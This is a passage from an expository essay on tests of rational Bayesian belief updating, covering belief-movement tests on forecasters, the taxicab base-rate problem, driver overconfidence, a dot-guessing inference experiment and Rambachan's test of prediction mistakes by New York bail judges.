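Beliefs can also be tested for coherence over time, without knowing what evidence the person saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind ought to be learning something. If *b*ₜ is the probability she gives to an event at time *t*, they define

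movement = Σ (bₜ₊₁ − bₜ)²

uncertainty = bₜ(1 − bₜ)

Uncertainty is highest at 50% and falls to zero when she is sure either way. If she follows Bayes' rule and her starting probability is correct, her movement should on average equal the reduction in her uncertainty.

Suppose she watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance that both land heads. She starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as her initial uncertainty.

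The general proof needs only a little algebra. Over a single step,

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2bₜ − 1)(bₜ − bₜ₊₁)

As in the strictest case that Molavi considered, her next belief must equal her present one on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. If the average is above zero, her beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%. This happens when people give too little weight to what they already knew or overreact to news. Underreacting to news usually has the opposite effect.

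One person's record is seldom enough to prove anything, because a rational person's beliefs can move a lot in an eventful year. By the tightest limit that Augenblick and Rabin could prove, a belief that started at 50% would have to swing between 30% and 70% about 13 times before we could reject Bayes' rule with 95% confidence. We can never reject it on the grounds that the beliefs in a single record moved too little. Suppose a politician has an even chance of getting through a long campaign without a disastrous remark, and will win if he does. If he makes none, a sensible observer's estimate of his chance of winning will rise from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, with almost no movement in total.

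Larger datasets can reveal much smaller departures. The 2019 working paper by Augenblick and Rabin analyses 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 volunteers, who predicted 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. The same people tended to move too much throughout the year, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two halves among those who made an above-average number of forecasts. Careless typing could also add movement, but the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%.

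The same paper also tests probabilities from two sources other than individuals. A website's algorithmic predictions of baseball games moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, but only 1.2% too much after the researchers removed very small trades. Individual bettors may be as changeable as the forecasters, with their errors partly cancelling out in the price.

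People in laboratory experiments more often react too little to new evidence than too much, but they tend to overreact when the evidence is weak. Most daily political news is probably weak evidence, which may explain why the forecasters overreacted.

Alternatively, the forecasters may have updated correctly but started out too confident. Suppose a woman gives a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time, and changes her mind only when she learns the outcome. Her average movement is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, but her initial uncertainty was only 0.09. She would fail the test badly, although her only mistake was in her starting beliefs. Smaller errors matter less. In simulations, the test hardly ever detected people who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%.

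The test also misses some obvious mistakes. A woman who always goes from 50% to 75%, whatever she hears, passes because the formula gives zero for any movement that starts at 50%. Someone who ignores half the news also passes, as long as she responds correctly to the rest. The standard requires people to be coherent and to be right on average about what they will learn.

### The taxicab problem

An experimenter who specifies the evidence can check each answer individually. The best-known example is a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. Of the city's cabs, 85% are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and when a court tested him, he identified each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

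We would expect 15 out of 100 such accidents to involve blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of these blue. He would also call 17 of the 85 green cabs blue. So 12 of the 29 cabs he calls blue, or 41%, are actually blue. Many people answer 80%, apparently ignoring how rare blue cabs are.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected that the answer of 41% depends on an assumption about how the witness decides what to say. Perhaps the court tested him with equal numbers of blue and green cabs. On the street, where he knows that blue cabs are rare, he might want a much clearer view before saying "blue". If his impressions of colour follow a bell curve and he tries to be right as often as possible, he will say "blue" for about 43% of blue cabs and 3% of green ones, so he has a 71% chance of being right when he says it. If only 5% of cabs were blue, he would be even more careful, and the chance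 would be 67%. Someone who thinks of the witness this way should therefore give nearly the same answer in both cases, and a psychologist might wrongly conclude that she ignores base rates.

Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, has long argued that Bayes' rule gives a single answer only after someone decides which statistics are relevant. The problem gives the share of the city's cabs that are blue, but the answer depends on the share of accidents like this one that blue cabs cause. Blue cabs may work more at night, or their drivers may be worse. Anyone who thinks that blue cabs cause half of such accidents should answer 80%.

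Both objections show that an answer of 80% can be reasonable, but it is less clear that they explain why people give it. The usual wording says that the court tested the witness under the conditions of that night, which suggests that his error rates would be the same. Few people are likely to have thought about how witnesses adjust their standards. Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version in which the two companies are the same size but green cabs cause 85% of the accidents, and people gave that figure more weight. Gigerenzer's supporters can say that people sensibly ignore statistics that may be irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people use a statistic when it suggests a cause, such as reckless drivers, and Bayes' rule makes no such distinction.

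Experiments with random draws leave much less to interpretation, yet the answers of over a third of El-Gamal and Grether's students were still closest to a rule that ignores the prior. Gigerenzer and others have found that people solve problems like the cab problem much more often when they are presented in whole numbers, as in the calculation with 100 accidents. This suggests that many wrong answers come from trouble with the arithmetic of percentages, although whole numbers also make it clearer which cases the experimenter wants people to count.

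The standard in these experiments is evidence-relative, but the experimenter decides what the evidence means, which is the difficulty that Shmaya and Yariv raised.

### Can most drivers be better than average?

A similar dispute concerns overconfidence. In many surveys, well over half of drivers say they drive better than the typical driver. They can't all be right, so psychologists have often concluded that people overrate themselves. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed that such a result can arise without any mistake in reasoning.

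Suppose half of new drivers are good and half are bad. Good drivers never cause an accident in their first year, and bad drivers have a 40% chance of causing one. After a year, 20% of all drivers have caused an accident and know that they are bad. The other 80% are the good drivers and the bad ones who were lucky. By Bayes' rule, each of them should be 50/80, or 62.5%, sure of being good. So 80% of drivers reasonably think that they are probably in the better half, even though some of them are bad drivers who were lucky.

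A survey that only asks people whether they are above average can't distinguish this from conceit. Asking how sure they are would help. In the example, the average probability that drivers give to being in the better half is 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%, which is the true proportion. If 80% of drivers were each 90% sure, the average would be at least 72%, which is too high for people whose beliefs are right on average. Benoît, Dubra and the psychologist Don Moore later ran stricter tests based on this reasoning, and did find overconfidence that the rational explanation could not account for.

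People usually interpret the surveys by asking whether drivers' ratings of themselves are accurate, and at most half of drivers can be in the better half. Benoît and Dubra instead ask whether the ratings are reasonable given the evidence the drivers have.

### Finding where a mistake comes from

People who clearly fall short of the best answer may have misunderstood the situation, reasoned badly or been careless. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) reports an experiment designed to separate these causes. Its 24 participants looked at a row of 100 dots representing children standing in a line. One child, chosen at random, had thrown a ball straight ahead, and the participants saw where it landed and had to guess who threw it. Long throws were less accurate than short ones.

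Suppose the children are spread along the line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a short throw typically lands 1 metre to one side. The best guess is a weighted average of the middle of the line and the place where the ball landed, and the weight on the ball is

2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

If the ball lands 3 metres from the middle, the best guess is that the child is 2.4 metres from the middle. For a long throw that typically lands 2 metres to one side, the weight is only 0.5, and the best guess is 1.5 metres.

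In most earlier experiments people had to learn the prior from experience, so a poor guess might have come from a poor memory of it. Here the prior stayed on the screen throughout. The researchers measured the efficiency of each guess, as in the bingo task.

People correctly gave more weight to the ball when the throw was short and when the children were widely spread, but they usually fell short of the best possible performance. Surprisingly, they did about as well when the children stood in two clusters as when they stood in one. In earlier experiments, people had sometimes needed thousands of trials to show any sign of using a prior with two peaks. Acerbi and colleagues conclude that people probably had difficulty learning such priors, not reasoning with them.

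To locate the remaining errors, they compared 24 models of the participants. Each model combined one of three ways of choosing with the presence or absence of three kinds of error, which were misjudging where the ball landed, misjudging how the children were spread, and occasionally not paying attention. People could also be wrong about how accurate the throws were. One of the ways of choosing was always to pick the best guess. The others made the probability of choosing a position *x* proportional to

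P(x | what the person saw)^κ

With κ = 1, a person who thinks one position is 80% likely and another 20% likely chooses the first 80% of the time, which psychologists call *probability matching*. With κ = 2, she chooses it 94% of the time, and as κ increases further, this percentage approaches 100%. The formula is again softmax choice, with the logarithm of the probability as the value and 1/κ as the noise parameter.

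In the model that best described people's choices, they are slightly wrong about how accurate the throws are, misjudge how the children are spread, occasionally stop paying attention, and choose somewhat at random while still favouring the more likely positions. Probability matching did worse, as did a model in which people imagine a few possible answers and average them.

This is about as close as any experiment has come to observing the planner separately from the person's beliefs, because the researchers controlled the prior, the evidence and the reward. But the separation isn't complete, because κ covers both noisy reasoning and noisy choice, and the researchers deliberately did not decide between them. All 24 models also assume that people use Bayes' rule at some stage, so a person who followed a completely different rule would still have been modelled as a noisy Bayesian.

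All three standards apply to the same guess. Acerbi and colleagues call a guess subjectively optimal if it meets the belief-relative standard, meaning that it is the best guess given the person's own idea of the task, even if that idea is wrong. Their measure of performance is evidence-relative, since it compares each guess with the best one anybody could make from the dots and the ball. The fact-relative standard counts only whether the guess finds the right child, and even a perfect reasoner would often fail it.

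### Judges deciding on bail

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what people want or what information they have. For example, a New York judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether he will return to court. If she releases many people who don't return, she may be bad at predicting, or she may think jailing someone unnecessarily is worse than releasing someone who doesn't come back. She may also jail someone whose record looks harmless because he told her in court that he was planning to leave the country.

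Nobody can also observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on artificial intelligence and judges, points out that if judges also respond to things the researcher can't see, jailed and released defendants are not random samples of the same group. The researcher therefore can't simply use the released defendants to infer what the jailed ones would have done.

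Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions could be rational. He then makes two assumptions that make rationality testable. The first is that some facts about defendants, such as whether they have missed court before, affect only the judge's predictions and not how much she minds jailing them, though other characteristics, such as race, may affect both. The second is that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges then see similar defendants, so what happens to the people whom lenient judges release limits how the defendants jailed by strict judges could have behaved if released.

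Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants who have never missed a court date. The lenient judge releases 90, and 9 of them fail to come back. If she had released all 100, at most 19 would have failed to come back: those 9 and the 10 she jailed. The strict judge releases 50, and 4 of them fail to come back. If the two groups are alike, at most 15 of the 50 she jailed, or 30%, would have failed to come back.

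Suppose the strict judge also sees 100 defendants who have missed court several times. She releases 40, and 16 of them, or 40%, fail to come back. A judge who predicts accurately releases everyone whose risk is below some level and jails everyone above it. That level would have to be at least 40%, the average risk of the people she released from the second group. It would also have to be at most 30%, because the average risk of those she jailed from the first group is no higher than that. No level satisfies both conditions. Private information can't explain her decisions, because it would already be part of her estimate of each person's risk.

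Rambachan looked for contradictions of this kind in decisions from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in their predictions. The rest may not predict well either, since a judge can make many mistakes without producing a contradiction that is visible in the data. The judges who failed this test responded too little to the difference between defendants with very low and very high risk, as the strict judge does in my example.

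A sceptic can question the assumption about preferences. Perhaps the strict judge thinks people arrested for the first time need the shock of a short stay in jail, and so minds jailing them less. Her decisions would then violate the assumption without showing any mistake about risk. Rambachan acknowledges that the test checks the assumption and the judges' beliefs about risk together, and finds the same minimum share of mistaken judges under several assumptions about which facts may affect preferences. This makes the result more convincing, but still less secure than the result for the tennis players, whose goal nobody disputes.

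The test doesn't show how the judges reach their decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes an earlier British study in which a few cues, considered in a fixed order, accounted well for bail decisions. For example, a judge might look first at what the prosecutor asks for, and consider nothing else if the prosecutor wants the defendant jailed. Such a rule could be quick and fairly accurate, but a judge who used it would underreact to the later cues. *Man and machine* suggests that judges may also make errors by responding to irrelevant things they notice in the courtroom.

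Whether an algorithm would do better than judges depends on which decisions it replaces. According to Rambachan, the judges' systematic mistakes are among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. An algorithm that replaces only the decisions about those defendants does at least as well as the judges under every weighting of missed court dates against jailing that he considers. An algorithm that replaces all of these judges' decisions does worse than they do under some weightings, possibly because they know things about the remaining defendants that the algorithm doesn't.

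The standard for the judges is fact-relative in the sense that it requires accuracy about the true rates for groups of defendants. A judge doesn't fail it just because one reliable-looking man she releases then disappears. A judge who does fail it isn't necessarily unreasonable. Like the woman who never risks washing only once, a strict judge seldom gets the evidence that would correct her, because she can't find out whether the people she jailed would have come back.
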